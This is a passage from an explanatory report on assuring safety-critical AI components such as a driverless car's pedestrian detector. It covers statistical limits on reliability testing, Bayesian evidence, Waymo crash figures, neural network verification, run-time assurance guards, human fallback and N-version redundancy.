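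Two papers from 1993 made this problem famous. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli used a slightly different target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. They also asked whether finding and fixing bugs would shorten the wait. In one experimental program, the chance of failure on a given input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years, because the bugs that cause frequent failures are found early and the remaining ones rarely cause any.

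Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives only one input a month and a computer can run each test in a tenth of a second, the average wait for a failure in testing drops to 16 days. An emergency shutdown system might come close to meeting these conditions, but a pedestrian detector that examines ten images a second does not.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches much the same conclusion by starting from a clean test and asking what an observer should then expect. If the observer starts with no opinion and sees t hours without failure, the probability of another s hours without failure is t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%. Rushby's *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems* puts the feasible testing for an airliner at about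 100,000 hours and the total working life of all aircraft of one type at about a billion hours. By the same formula, 100,000 test hours without failure would give only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of no failure during that working life.

Computers have become much faster since 1993, so engineers can now simulate enormous amounts of driving or flying. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that this helps, but point out that the doubt is then about whether the simulator and the program that checks its answers are correct. If a simulator draws rain on a camera lens incorrectly, a billion simulated hours will repeat the mistake. They also say they never set a universal limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on what evidence its makers can realistically collect.

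### What earlier evidence can add

Airliners fly safely with software that nobody tested for three billion hours, so the engineers' confidence must come partly from elsewhere. Rushby explains it with a formula. Let q be the probability that the software has no faults at all, and f the probability that it fails in any given hour if it does have faults. The probability of surviving n hours is then

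q + (1 − q)(1 − f)ⁿ.

As n grows, the part after the plus sign shrinks towards zero, but q stays the same. If careful development justifies 90 per cent confidence that the software is free of faults, the software has at least a 90 per cent chance of never failing, however long it runs. That is not enough alone, because one aircraft type in ten would still have a fault. But a new type enters service with only a few aircraft, so its makers at first need confidence only in the first few months, and each period without failure then supports confidence in a longer one.

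This reasoning suits a short program that engineers can check against written requirements. It helps little with the driverless car's pedestrian detector, because nobody could seriously claim that a learned detector has no faults. Its q is therefore close to zero, and the case for relying on it depends almost entirely on how often it fails.

Conservative Bayesian inference combines weaker prior evidence with testing. Before the test, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that the failure rate is below this figure". Many probability distributions for the failure rate fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the lowest confidence in the component after testing. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires the assessor to choose a single distribution before the test. Few assessors could defend such a detailed choice, and it strongly affects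 the result when the test produces few or no failures.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied the method to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose a manufacturer is 90 per cent confident, before any road test, that its car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, and wants to be 95 per cent confident that it is at least as safe as one. Under the most pessimistic assumption consistent with that initial confidence, the remaining 10 per cent is the probability that the car is only just more dangerous than a human driver, because that possibility takes the most testing to rule out.

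The odds in the car's favour start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1, so the test has to slightly more than double them. This takes 69 million miles without a death, compared with 275 million under the 3/p rule, which does not include earlier evidence. If the manufacturer starts with only 10 per cent confidence, the odds start at 1 to 9 and have to improve 171-fold, which takes 476 million miles.

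These results depend heavily on the manufacturer's initial confidence. If it claims 90 per cent when its evidence justifies only 10, then after 69 million clean miles it will report 95 per cent confidence when only 19 per cent is justified. Before the road test, the manufacturer therefore needs evidence that supports a definite claim about the failure rate. Zhao and colleagues suggest getting this evidence from simulations, or from verifying simple backup systems that contain no machine learning. A company's good reputation is much weaker evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an assessor who starts with no opinion and sees a development method succeed n times out of n should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90 per cent takes eight successes with similar products, each confirmed to have met its target.

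Both kinds of calculation usually treat the tests as independent, but road tests are not, since a car that passes the same crossing a thousand times has not faced a thousand different tests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) accounts for doubt about independence and shows that a very long record without failures can eventually lower the justified confidence, because it becomes a reason to suspect that the tests are too alike.

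### Waymo's record on injuries

Driverless cars need much less evidence than airliners because the human drivers they replace crash so often. The largest body of evidence comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Waymo's *Safety Impact* covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. It compares the number of crashes Waymo's cars had, whoever was at fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

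| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Injury involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury, front-to-rear collision | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Chance cannot explain differences this large. With 7 pedestrian crashes, the 95 per cent range for the underlying average is roughly 3 to 14, and even 14 would be 85 per cent below the human figure. Waymo chose the method, but an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), had a similar result. It examined about 50 million earlier driverless miles, excluded incidents that a person would not normally report to the police, and found that Waymo's cars had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Other companies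 do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

The results cover ordinary streets, not freeways, in the cities where Waymo operates, which rarely get snow. They also depend on the whole car, including its cautious speeds, lidar, radar and route choices, so they do not show how often its cameras miss a pedestrian.

The front-to-rear figure is relevant to unnecessary braking. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear, and this type had the smallest reduction in the table. Some of these crashes may have happened because a Waymo car braked without good reason and the vehicle behind hit it, as in the lorry example. Others were surely the fault of inattentive drivers, and the published totals do not separate the two.

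An assessor needs detailed records to tell missed dangers from false alarms. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines logs that show when a safety monitor failed but not how. In such logs, four failures in 50,000 decisions could be four missed dangers, four false alarms or a mixture. The paper finds that even a deliberately cautious analysis of this data can be dangerously optimistic. False alarms are also hard to recognise afterwards. If a car brakes and nobody gets hurt, the outcome does not show that braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened if the car had not braked.

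### Deaths and software updates

Waymo's record is much less informative about deaths. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that American drivers have had about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles since 2014, which would mean three or four over Waymo's 271 million miles. Under the 3/p rule, showing that a car is at least as safe as the average driver of 2013 takes 275 million miles without a death, or about 435 million with one death. Waymo's mileage would therefore be just short of the minimum even if none of its crashes had been fatal. Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, and it acknowledges that it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

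The national average may also be the wrong comparison, because it includes fast rural roads. If human drivers on Waymo's streets kill half as many people per mile, the required distance doubles.

There is indirect evidence from Waymo, which reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the cars avoid mistakes that kill people today, such as speeding. But the sample contained only crashes that human drivers had, so the study could not reveal a new kind of crash that only a learned detector would cause.

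A more awkward problem is that the software keeps changing. Waymo's totals combine all its releases, which is reasonable for measuring the service's past performance, but a passenger today rides with the latest one. If the fleet drives four million miles a week and gets a major update every eight weeks, each release covers 32 million miles. A release as deadly as the average human driver would have about a 70 per cent chance of covering that distance without a death, so a record without deaths would be very weak evidence that the release was safer. Injury crashes are more useful. Over those eight weeks there would be about 120 at the human rate and about 20 at Waymo's usual rate, so the company would notice a general decline in safety within a week or two.

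A narrow fault could still escape notice. If an update stopped the car from recognising people lying in the road, and this killed one person every 50 million miles, the injury rate would rise by only about 3 per cent. Yet that fault alone would kill people at nearly twice the rate that human drivers do.

Conservative Bayesian inference can partly determine how much old evidence still counts after a change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, considered an easier case, in which the car stays the same but the driving season changes from winter to summer. With an assessor 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 winter driving situations without a failure replaced only about 120 in summer. They leave software updates for later work. For an update, the assessor would need reason to believe that the new version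 is no worse, and Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can reduce reliability. Such a reason is hard to find for a retrained detector, because its output for any image may have changed.

Zhao and colleagues describe one way to keep using more of the evidence gathered before an update. If a simple safety system that never changes provides most of the protection, the overall crash rate may stay fairly constant while the learned parts improve. But an updated detector can make different mistakes, which the safety system may handle less well.

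### What mathematicians can prove about a neural network

Testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. A proof is attractive for a component with many possible inputs because it can cover every input in a range, including ones nobody has thought of.

A toy network shows the method. It has one input, x, between 0 and 2, and two units. The first computes x and the second computes x − 1, and each replaces a negative result with zero. The output is the first unit minus the second, and engineers want to prove that it never exceeds 1. A quick estimate that treats the units separately gives an upper limit of 2, because the first unit can reach 2 and the second can be 0. That limit is too high because the two extremes can't happen together. Splitting the range at 1 fixes this. When x is at most 1, the second unit gives 0 and the output is x, which is at most 1. When x is above 1, the output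 is x − (x − 1), which is exactly 1. These two cases cover every possible input, so the output never exceeds 1.

Real verifiers do the same with far more units. They calculate bounds, split the problem where the bounds are too loose, and continue until they have proved the claim, found an input that breaks it or run out of time. Each split can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units could in principle require 2³⁰⁰ of them. A good verifier eliminates most of these in large groups.

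The classic success in proving statements about neural networks came in 2017, when Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University applied a verifier called Reluplex to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that tells a drone whether to turn and how sharply. Its designers had stored the advice in a table of about two gigabytes, and researchers had trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it in a fraction of the space. Each network had 300 hidden units, about 13,000 weights and only five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Reluplex proved, for example, that if another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching, the network will not rate "clear of conflict" as the best advice. It also found an input for which one network broke an expected rule, and it ran out of time on some other questions.

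Since then, verifiers have improved a great deal, and an annual competition compares them. The 2025 round had eight teams, with 16 regular sets of problems and 9 extended ones (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Teams could not change their tools' settings after seeing the final problems. In the latest round, the organisers ran every tool on standard hardware to compare speed and the size of problem each could handle (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The 2022 round included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, more than 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network.

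That comparison overstates the progress, because the statements proved about image networks are usually much weaker. For ACAS Xu, the verifier proved something about a whole class of encounters between aircraft. For an image classifier, a verifier typically starts with one photograph and proves that the answer stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. This rules out some deliberate attempts to fool the network. But if a pedestrian in the photograph takes one step to the left, many pixels change by far more than that, and the proof no longer applies. The proof also shows only that the answer is stable. If the network misses the pedestrian in the original photograph, a valid proof may show that it misses them in every slightly altered version too.

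### Why nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like

The statements are weaker partly because computing power is limited, but also because it is hard to define what must be proved. To prove that a detector finds every pedestrian, engineers would need a mathematical statement of which images contain one. With ACAS Xu, they could write "another aircraft is close and straight ahead" directly in terms of the inputs, which were distances and angles. A camera supplies millions of brightness values, and no single value shows whether a person is present.

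Pedestrians are hard to define by rules. A rule about legs excludes someone in a long coat or a wheelchair, while one about upright shapes excludes someone who has fallen and probably includes a bollard. A photograph of a person on the side of a bus can produce almost the same pixels as a real person. Engineers could keep adding exceptions, but a formula that sorted every image correctly would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, so the neural network would be unnecessary. People use machine learning for this task because they can recognise pedestrians without being able to write the rule. As Rushby points out, the training data takes the place of explicit requirements.

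Researchers can prove more if they add a mathematical model of the street and the camera. They could then show, for instance, that the detector finds every person the model can draw at any distance up to 50 metres. The result would depend on the model's accuracy, so somebody would have to test whether its people look enough like real ones. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a proof is about a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and that the description may not match the world. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls current proposals for "guaranteed safe" AI, which rely on such models, speculative.

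### AI-written proofs for the rest of the software

Engineers can prove properties of ordinary code too, but the work has traditionally been slow and expensive. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took experts about 20 person-years. Language models can also write proofs. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects this to make verification cheap enough to use on much more software.

The model's own reliability hardly matters when it writes proofs because, as Kleppmann explains, a small and separately verified program checks each proof and rejects invalid ones, so the model has to try again. No comparable checker exists for a language model's answer about whether a photograph contains a pedestrian.

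People still have to check that the proved statement is the one they need. For example, a proof might show that no input can make a program crash with a memory error, but the program could still compute the wrong answer.

The driverless car has plenty of conventional code that would benefit from proof. Separate programs copy images from the camera, resize them for the neural network, count the detectors' votes and send the command to the brakes. A memory error in any of these programs could stop the car from braking even if the detectors had recognised the pedestrian. Engineers can state what each program should do, so they can prove that it does it. They can also prove that the program running the neural network multiplies and adds correctly, but the network would still miss the pedestrians that its weights cause it to miss.

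Cheaper proofs might not prevent many air accidents, since Bloomfield and Rushby trace modern aircraft software failures to wrong requirements rather than to code that failed to meet them. The benefit could be larger in industries that check their code less thoroughly than aviation does. Proofs could also supply some of the prior evidence that conservative Bayesian inference needs. If a car has a simple emergency system with no learned parts, a proof of its code is a much better reason for confidence than the manufacturer's reputation, and could reduce the number of test miles needed. But if that system relies on the pedestrian detector to know when to act, the proof doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the detector's miss rate.

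## Can a system be built so that safety does not rest on the AI component?

If neither testing nor proof can show that the pedestrian detector is reliable enough, the car's makers can try to design the car so that the detector's mistakes cause no harm. The usual way is a guarded architecture, in which a simpler component checks what the AI component is about to do and takes over if the result would be dangerous.

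In 2001, the computer scientist Lui Sha described Simplex, a design that pairs a high-performance controller with a simpler one that engineers can assure thoroughly. Crenshaw (2008), a doctoral student of Sha's, explains that the combination keeps the safety of the simple controller and gains the features of the complex one. The guard only has to check whether obeying the complex controller's command would leave the system in a safe state. Engineers can often work that out even when they can't tell whether the command is the right one.

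*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), from the standards body ASTM, applies this idea to aviation under the name "run-time assurance". ASTM lists this edition, F3269-21, as active. The standard is mainly for drones, but makers of crewed aircraft may be able to use parts of it.

Suppose an AI autopilot flies a drone that must stay below 120 metres. The autopilot proposes a command, such as a climb. An "input manager" checks that the height readings are possible and consistent with each other. A monitor then compares the height with a trigger threshold, which the designers set at 110 metres. If the drone climbs above 110 metres, a switch disconnects the autopilot and connects a fallback, a simple program that levels the drone off and brings it down. The monitor may return control to the autopilot once the drone is safely below the threshold.

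The 10 metres between the threshold and the limit give the guard time to stop the climb. If the drone climbs at 5 metres a second and the guard needs 1.5 seconds to stop it, the drone can rise another 7.5 metres. ASTM requires designers to account for every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. A lower threshold would be safer but would interrupt more flights that were never going to break the limit, so designers also have to choose an acceptable rate of false alarms.

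The best-known guard of this kind protects against human error. On US Air Force F-16 fighters, an automatic system takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, steers it away and returns control to the pilot. ASTM describes the pilot as the "unassured function". NASA, which helped develop the system, credited it with saving nine lives by about 2020. Because the system acts only when a crash is imminent, it seldom interferes with pilots who would have pulled up anyway.

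### The case for assuming almost nothing about the AI

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* that engineers should treat AI components as untrusted black boxes and check them from outside. In their view, neither testing nor engineers' limited understanding of a learned component can justify relying on it. Better training and internal safeguards are welcome, but they don't put a firm limit on how often the component fails, so confidence in the system has to come from the parts around it.

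This approach also means that a safety argument based on an unchanged guard can remain valid after the detector is updated. ASTM likewise expects designers to be able to change the unassured function after certification with little extra approval work. It also warns them not to use a guard to compensate for a badly designed function, because the guard has to work every time the function makes a mistake.

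Bloomfield and Rushby accept that their approach suits some systems much better than others. A guard that keeps a drone inside a fixed block of airspace can work without AI, because it needs only conventional navigation to find the drone's position and conventional guidance to turn it back. A guard for a car has to locate people, which normally takes machine learning. If it relies on the same detector as the rest of the car, it will also miss any pedestrian the detector misses. Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the task, for example by running a driverless shuttle on its own fenced track, where it has far less to recognise than on a public street.

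### The guard becomes the critical component

Under the ASTM standard, the monitor, switch and fallback must reach the assurance level that the hazard assessment requires. If the AI's mistakes could be catastrophic, they need the highest level.

Suppose an AI autopilot makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours, and the aircraft may have a catastrophe no more than once in a billion hours. The guard must then stop all but one in a million of these mistakes. Even a guard that never breaks down would miss this target if its designers overlooked a type of mistake that accounts for 1 per cent of the total. The aircraft would then have a catastrophe once in 100,000 hours, which is 10,000 times too often.

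ASTM therefore requires designers to calculate the guard's coverage, meaning the conditions in which a monitor can detect the problem and a fallback can deal with it. They may use the system only within that coverage. A monitor that detects a stall is of little use when the aircraft is too low for any fallback to recover it.

The switch is both a must-work and a must-not-work function, because it has to disconnect the AI when necessary but could cause an accident by doing so at the wrong moment. Like any backup, the fallback can hide a fault, so designers also need a way to detect failures in the guard.

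*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) applies aviation's pairing of levels A and C to this design, with the guard at DAL A and the AI function at DAL C. The manufacturer could use this reduction only once in the design. The guard would have to detect every failure of the AI function in all operating conditions, and it would have to keep working despite any such failure. Separate hardware might meet the last condition, but Fenn and colleagues are unsure whether anyone can meet the others. Even if all the conditions were met, the manufacturer could not treat the AI function as a complete black box, because it would still have to reach level C.

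### A radar check for the driverless car

The carmaker could add a radar that applies the brakes when it detects something ahead and the AI has not responded. Conventional software can process the radar signal, so this safeguard does not need the pedestrian detector.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, or 13.9 metres a second, and can slow by 8 metres per second every second. It needs 12 metres to stop. The radar takes 0.2 seconds to confirm an object, the monitor and switch take 0.1 seconds, and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to reach full force. The car travels another 7 metres in those 0.5 seconds, so the guard has to act when the pedestrian is at least 19 metres away, or 21 metres with a small margin.

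The guard should not act much earlier, because the AI may be about to brake more gently. A comfortable stop, slowing by 3 metres per second every second, takes 32 metres plus the same 7 metres travelled during the delay, so the AI should start to respond at about 39 metres. The car travels from there to the 21-metre point in 1.3 seconds, which is all the time the AI has before the guard makes an emergency stop.

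If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead, the guard acts too late to prevent a collision, and the car hits them at about 29 kilometres an hour. The car could stop in 15 metres only if it were travelling at 43 kilometres an hour or less. The safe envelope therefore has to include a speed limit for places where people might step out.

False alarms are harder to calculate because they depend on the streets, but how often they happen relative to the AI's misses matters a great deal. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive 200 kilometres a day. The radar mistakes something harmless for an obstacle once in 10,000 kilometres, and the AI misses a pedestrian in the car's path once in 10 million. In 50 days, the fleet makes 1,000 needless emergency stops and has one chance to save a pedestrian. If a lorry is close behind in one needless stop in 100, and hits the car one time in 20 when it is, the guard causes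 on average half a collision for each chance to save a pedestrian, which may be worth accepting. With ten times as many false alarms, it would cause five. To reduce false alarms, the radar could take another 0.2 seconds to confirm each object, but the guard would then have to start checking nearly 3 metres further away.

This guard also doesn't stop the AI from braking hard for no reason. The makers could let the AI brake gently at any time but allow hard braking only when the radar detects something, instead of letting the radar veto all braking when it detects nothing. But if the radar missed a pedestrian whom the AI recognised only 25 metres away, the car would brake gently and still hit them at about 33 kilometres an hour.

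Bloomfield and Rushby point out that emergency braking protects against only some kinds of crash. One study sorted human drivers' accidents into 37 categories, and tests found existing automatic brakes ineffective against side-on collisions at junctions. The rest of the car also has to be designed to work with the emergency braking system. In their example, the AI correctly identifies an object as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, but the emergency system detects only an obstruction and brakes hard.

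They suggest adding a layer between the two that would treat the box as a possible obstacle and change lanes early. Nuclear plants have a similar layer, a limitation system meant to keep the reactor within safe bounds before the shutdown system has to act. In a car, the middle layer could use AI because it would mainly serve to make emergency stops rare, and the simpler backup would still provide the assurance. The middle layer helps with false alarms only if it acts before the radar does, so it can't help if the radar suddenly reports an object that isn't there.

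### Letting the guard use some of the AI's output

A guard that ignores everything the AI produces is bound to be crude. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) try to improve such a guard without losing its guarantee. They start from an earlier design, Perception Simplex, which uses lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) and ordinary geometry to detect obstacles without identifying them. It provably detects any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the scanner and its settings. Engineers use this to calculate the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time.

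With invented values of 0.02 for k and 0.3 metres for b, the guarantee covers a child 1.1 metres tall at up to 40 metres. It covers a person lying in the road, 0.4 metres high, only within 5 metres, so stopping in time is guaranteed only if the car is moving very slowly.

Perception Simplex also brakes for obstacles that are close to the car but not in its lane. In the new design, the safety layer uses the AI's lane detection to decide how to respond. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, eases off the accelerator for one in the next lane and ignores anything further away.

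Safety standards normally forbid this use of unverified information. Bansal and colleagues allow the safety layer, which guards the AI's obstacle detection, to use the output of another AI function only if neither function depends on the other, directly or through other functions. Lane detection meets this condition in their system. A program that prepares sensor data for the obstacle detector does not, because one fault in it could make the detector miss an obstacle and also mislead the safety layer. The condition also excludes functions that depend on the obstacle detector's results, since the analysis does not cover the feedback loop this would create.

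They prove that the guarantee still holds under this condition, so the car stops if obstacle detection fails but lane detection works. If both fail, neither Perception Simplex nor the new design guarantees anything, but the new design is riskier. Suppose a lane fault causes an accident by itself with probability 0.2, a missed obstacle causes one with probability 0.5 when there is no safety layer, and a lane fault misleads the safety layer with probability 0.4. When both functions fail, the chance of an accident is 0.6 without a safety layer, 0.2 with Perception Simplex and 0.36 with the new design.

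"Independence" here has a narrower meaning than is usual in safety engineering. Neither function uses the other's output, but both use the same sensors, and in the main experiments one driving model produces both outputs. Glare or an unusual road surface might therefore disrupt both at once. Bansal and colleagues assume that lane detection is correct, arguing that a car needs it to drive safely anyway, just as it needs working brakes. This argument is only partly convincing, because a brief lane error on an empty road may hurt nobody, but in this design the same error could make the safety layer ignore a pedestrian.

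They tested the design in a driving simulator, running each arrangement ten times. To imitate a missed obstacle, they replayed the AI's actions from a run on a clear road. With an obstacle in the car's lane, the unguarded AI crashed every time, while both guarded versions stopped every time. With an obstacle beside the lane, no version crashed, but Perception Simplex finished the route only once, compared with seven times for the new design. In a separate simulator, where the safety layer sent the AI information about the obstacle and let it plan again before braking, the car completed 29 of 39 runs.

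These results suggest the design removes many needless stops. But the guarantee applies only when the sensors work and the obstacles are stationary, so it does not cover a pedestrian walking into the road.

### When there is no safe state within reach

A guard works well if a simple program can check the safety limit, the fallback can reach a safe state in time, and the monitor does not need the AI's own perception. The F-16 system meets all three conditions because it can compare the aircraft's path with a terrain map, and the aircraft normally has clear sky above to escape into.

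For a car, the safe state is usually a halt, but stopping can create other dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby note that San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which driverless taxis got in the way of emergency crews. A vehicle can also gradually lose the ability to reach a safe state. For example, a drone could avoid every obstacle and still use up the battery charge it needed to reach a landing site. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) states that most guards for driving check for immediate problems such as a collision. Its own guard checks whether a command would leave the vehicle with enough resources to finish its mission.

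An aircraft close to landing is a particularly hard case. Suppose an AI component guides an airliner by finding the runway in camera images. A few kilometres out, the guard can respond to any doubt by abandoning the landing and climbing away. But the aircraft keeps sinking while the engines take several seconds to reach full thrust. If it loses 15 metres before it starts to climb, a guard that acts below 15 metres can't prevent it from touching the ground, which may not be runway if the AI was wrong. At a normal rate of descent, those last 15 metres take about four seconds. Once the aircraft has landed and put its engines into reverse, the pilots normally have to stop, even if there is something on the runway ahead.

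The monitor has limits too. Satellite navigation and a stored map could show whether the aircraft is lined up with the runway without using the AI's cameras, but they could not show that a fire engine has just driven onto the runway.

Airliners that land automatically in thick fog have no fallback in the last part of the landing. Above a set height, often 30 to 60 metres, the crew abandons the landing if part of the landing system fails. Below it, the remaining channels have to complete the landing, so engineers provide enough of them to survive a failure. An AI component could share this work if conventional channels could finish the landing without it, but then the aircraft would hardly need the AI. Otherwise, the AI would need the highest level of assurance.

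### A person as the fallback

The ASTM standard allows a person to act as the fallback, but people are poor at watching for rare events. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a moving pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They began to miss more of the jumps within the first half hour.

Supervising a good AI system is even duller. If the AI makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours, someone who supervises it for 1,500 hours a year will face one or two a year. If its makers make these mistakes ten times rarer, the supervisor will face one about every seven years and will have little practice in dealing with them.

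People also need time to take over. A 2019 analysis by Zhang and colleagues of 129 studies of automated driving found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average, with averages in individual experiments ranging from under 1 second to nearly 20. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels 38 metres in 2.7 seconds and then needs 12 metres to brake, for a total of 50 metres, compared with 19 metres for the radar guard. Most such experiments gave the driver a signal to take over, but a detector that has missed a pedestrian gives no signal, so the supervisor has to notice the danger unaided. The operator of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had been looking at a phone until about a second before the impact.

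An attentive person can still misunderstand the situation. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a 1989 British Midland flight whose left engine failed. The pilots thought the smoke in the cabin came from the right engine, partly because of how earlier versions of the aircraft worked, so they shut that engine down. Several instruments pointed to the left engine, but the pilots kept to their first explanation, and 47 people died.

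Human supervisors are much more useful when they have their own source of information and minutes or hours to respond instead of a second. Examples include the spacecraft crew with an hour and a half to restore the oxygen supply and a pharmacist who works out a dose before seeing the AI's recommendation. A remote supervisor could also help a driverless car that has stopped safely but can't find a way round roadworks.

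### Which arrangement suits which failure

A full guard is one of several arrangements. Fenn and colleagues compare older aviation designs with newer proposals for AI, and each has a different main problem.

| Arrangement | How it works | Main problem with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Single channel | The AI works alone | No accepted way to measure its failure rate |
| Monitor only | A monitor blocks or flags bad outputs | The function is lost when the monitor acts |
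| Backup only | A second system takes over when the AI reports a failure | The AI may not detect its own errors |
| Run-time assurance | A monitor switches to a backup | Hard to specify what the monitor should detect |
| Value overriding | A worst-case value replaces an uncertain estimate | The AI can be wrong but confident |
| Function modification | Assured software adjusts the output | It can't restore an object the AI missed |
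| Input partitioning | Conventional software handles inputs the AI does badly on | The AI still needs the full assurance level |

A monitor alone suits a must-not-work function, because blocking the output is safe. A backup suits a must-work function, but only if something reliably detects that the AI has failed. The car's braking is both kinds of function, so neither arrangement is enough.

Function modification can compensate for small errors in a detector's output. A detector usually draws a box around each person it finds, and the box may be slightly too small. Researchers have proved how much a program must enlarge the boxes to contain the whole object in every case where the detector found it during development. This could stop a car from passing too close to someone's arm, but it doesn't help if the detector misses the person completely.

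Input partitioning has worked for ACAS Xu, the drone collision-avoidance system. Neural networks handle most encounters, and part of the original lookup table of advice handles the encounters where the networks perform badly. The car's makers have no equivalent table to use for detecting pedestrians.

The makers could still use a monitor with its own sensor to check the conditions. A light meter, for example, could make the car slow down when a street is darker than those in the detector's tests. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) include such an "environmental guard" in their templates for safety arguments, alongside guards for a component's health and its behaviour. An environmental guard is cheap and fairly easy to assure, but it catches only difficulties that its makers thought of. The light meter would not respond to someone wearing an unusual coat in good light. Fenn and colleagues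 note that many monitors for unfamiliar inputs are themselves machine-learning models, so their value depends on whether they fail on different inputs from the detector.

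## Do two AI components give real redundancy?

A second machine-learning model helps only if it recognises pedestrians that the first one misses. Engineers who multiply the two miss rates assume that the second model is as likely to recognise those pedestrians as any others. Researchers have tested this assumption on ordinary software since the 1980s and on AI models more recently, and it has usually been wrong.

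### Copies of the same model

A trained network normally gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. If the driverless car runs two copies of its pedestrian detector on the same camera image, both miss the same pedestrians. If one copy misses 1 per cent of pedestrians, adding more copies does not lower that rate.

Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026), in *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, nevertheless recommend running several identical or equivalent AI components in parallel. Their example is a power grid in which a second AI controller takes over if a cyberattack, a hardware fault or a faulty sensor disables the first.

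This is good advice for hardware faults, as long as the copy runs on another computer. It deals with a faulty sensor only if the second controller has its own sensor, and it may not stop a cyberattack, since a flaw that let the attacker into one copy is also in the other. It does nothing about errors the model learned in training. If the training data contained few very hot evenings, both controllers may underestimate demand on the next one. Because they will agree, a monitor that looks for disagreement will not detect the error. Tukur and colleagues say that this kind of redundancy reduces dependence on a single algorithm, but identical copies cannot do that. They separately recommend comparing models with different designs and training data, which is more likely to work.

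Copies of the same model sometimes give different answers. A language model's output is usually partly random, so one copy may avoid another's mistake. Two copies of a detector with separate cameras receive slightly different images.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run in parallel, and the system uses the majority's answer. Designers hope that separate teams will make different mistakes.

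The best-known test of this is Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were not allowed to discuss the project with each other, and each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared every result with that of a reference program.

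The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs. This actually happened on 1,255, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and students at both universities made the same mistakes. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. The angle is 0 degrees if the other two points are on the same side of it and 180 degrees if they are on opposite sides. More than one programmer remembered only one of these cases.

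Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students objected. They argued that the student programmers had worked too casually and tested too little, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study, six teams produced programs with 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these faults was identical.

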